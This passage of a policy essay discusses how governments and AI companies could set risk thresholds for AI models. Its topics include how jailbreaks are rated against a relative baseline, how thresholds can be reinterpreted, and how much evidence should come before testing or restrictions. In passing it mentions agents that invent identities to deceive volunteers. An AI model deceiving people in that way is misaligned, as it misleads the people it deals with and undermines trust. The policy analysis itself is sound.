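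Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks uses the tools that exist at the time as its baseline. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This baseline is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but it can hide a steady rise in danger. If a rule applies when a new model adds ten percentage points to attackers' success rate, five successive models that each add three points would raise that rate by 15 points without triggering the rule.

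An absolute line avoids this problem, but once an open-weight model has crossed it, restricting one company's product achieves little. Governments could use an absolute line to decide when to strengthen defences, and a relative one to decide whether to restrict a particular model.

A fixed rule also cannot cover dangers that nobody has listed. A threshold written in early July would probably not have mentioned agents that invent identities to deceive volunteers. The June restriction had faults, but the officials who imposed it were free to react to something new. A government with thresholds should therefore keep some freedom to act below them, as long as it publishes its reasons. Anthropic used similar freedom when it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk but added stronger safeguards to the public version because the model had performed so well.

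A harder objection to answer is that people can move or reinterpret a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, but called this a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. The threshold depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and Anthropic thought this might now be possible in a few areas. A company with a product to launch has an interest in reading such a rule leniently. A numerical threshold set by a public body would be harder to reinterpret, but also harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

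Ministers may also refuse to bind themselves to a fixed rule. This is reasonable when the action is drastic, because the rule could force them to take it after one misleading test. They have less reason to refuse when the action is small. In the earlier worked example, restricting a model is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 5%. Suppose the regulator instead delays the release to run the better test, at a loss of 0.5 units, and restricts the model only if the test flags it. This is better than immediate release once the chance of danger passes about 1.3%.

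A government could therefore require little evidence before seeking more testing or a public explanation, and much more before imposing restrictions. A British minister could start by promising to respond publicly within a month whenever UK AISI breaks the safeguards on a new model. That would not require a new law or international agreement.
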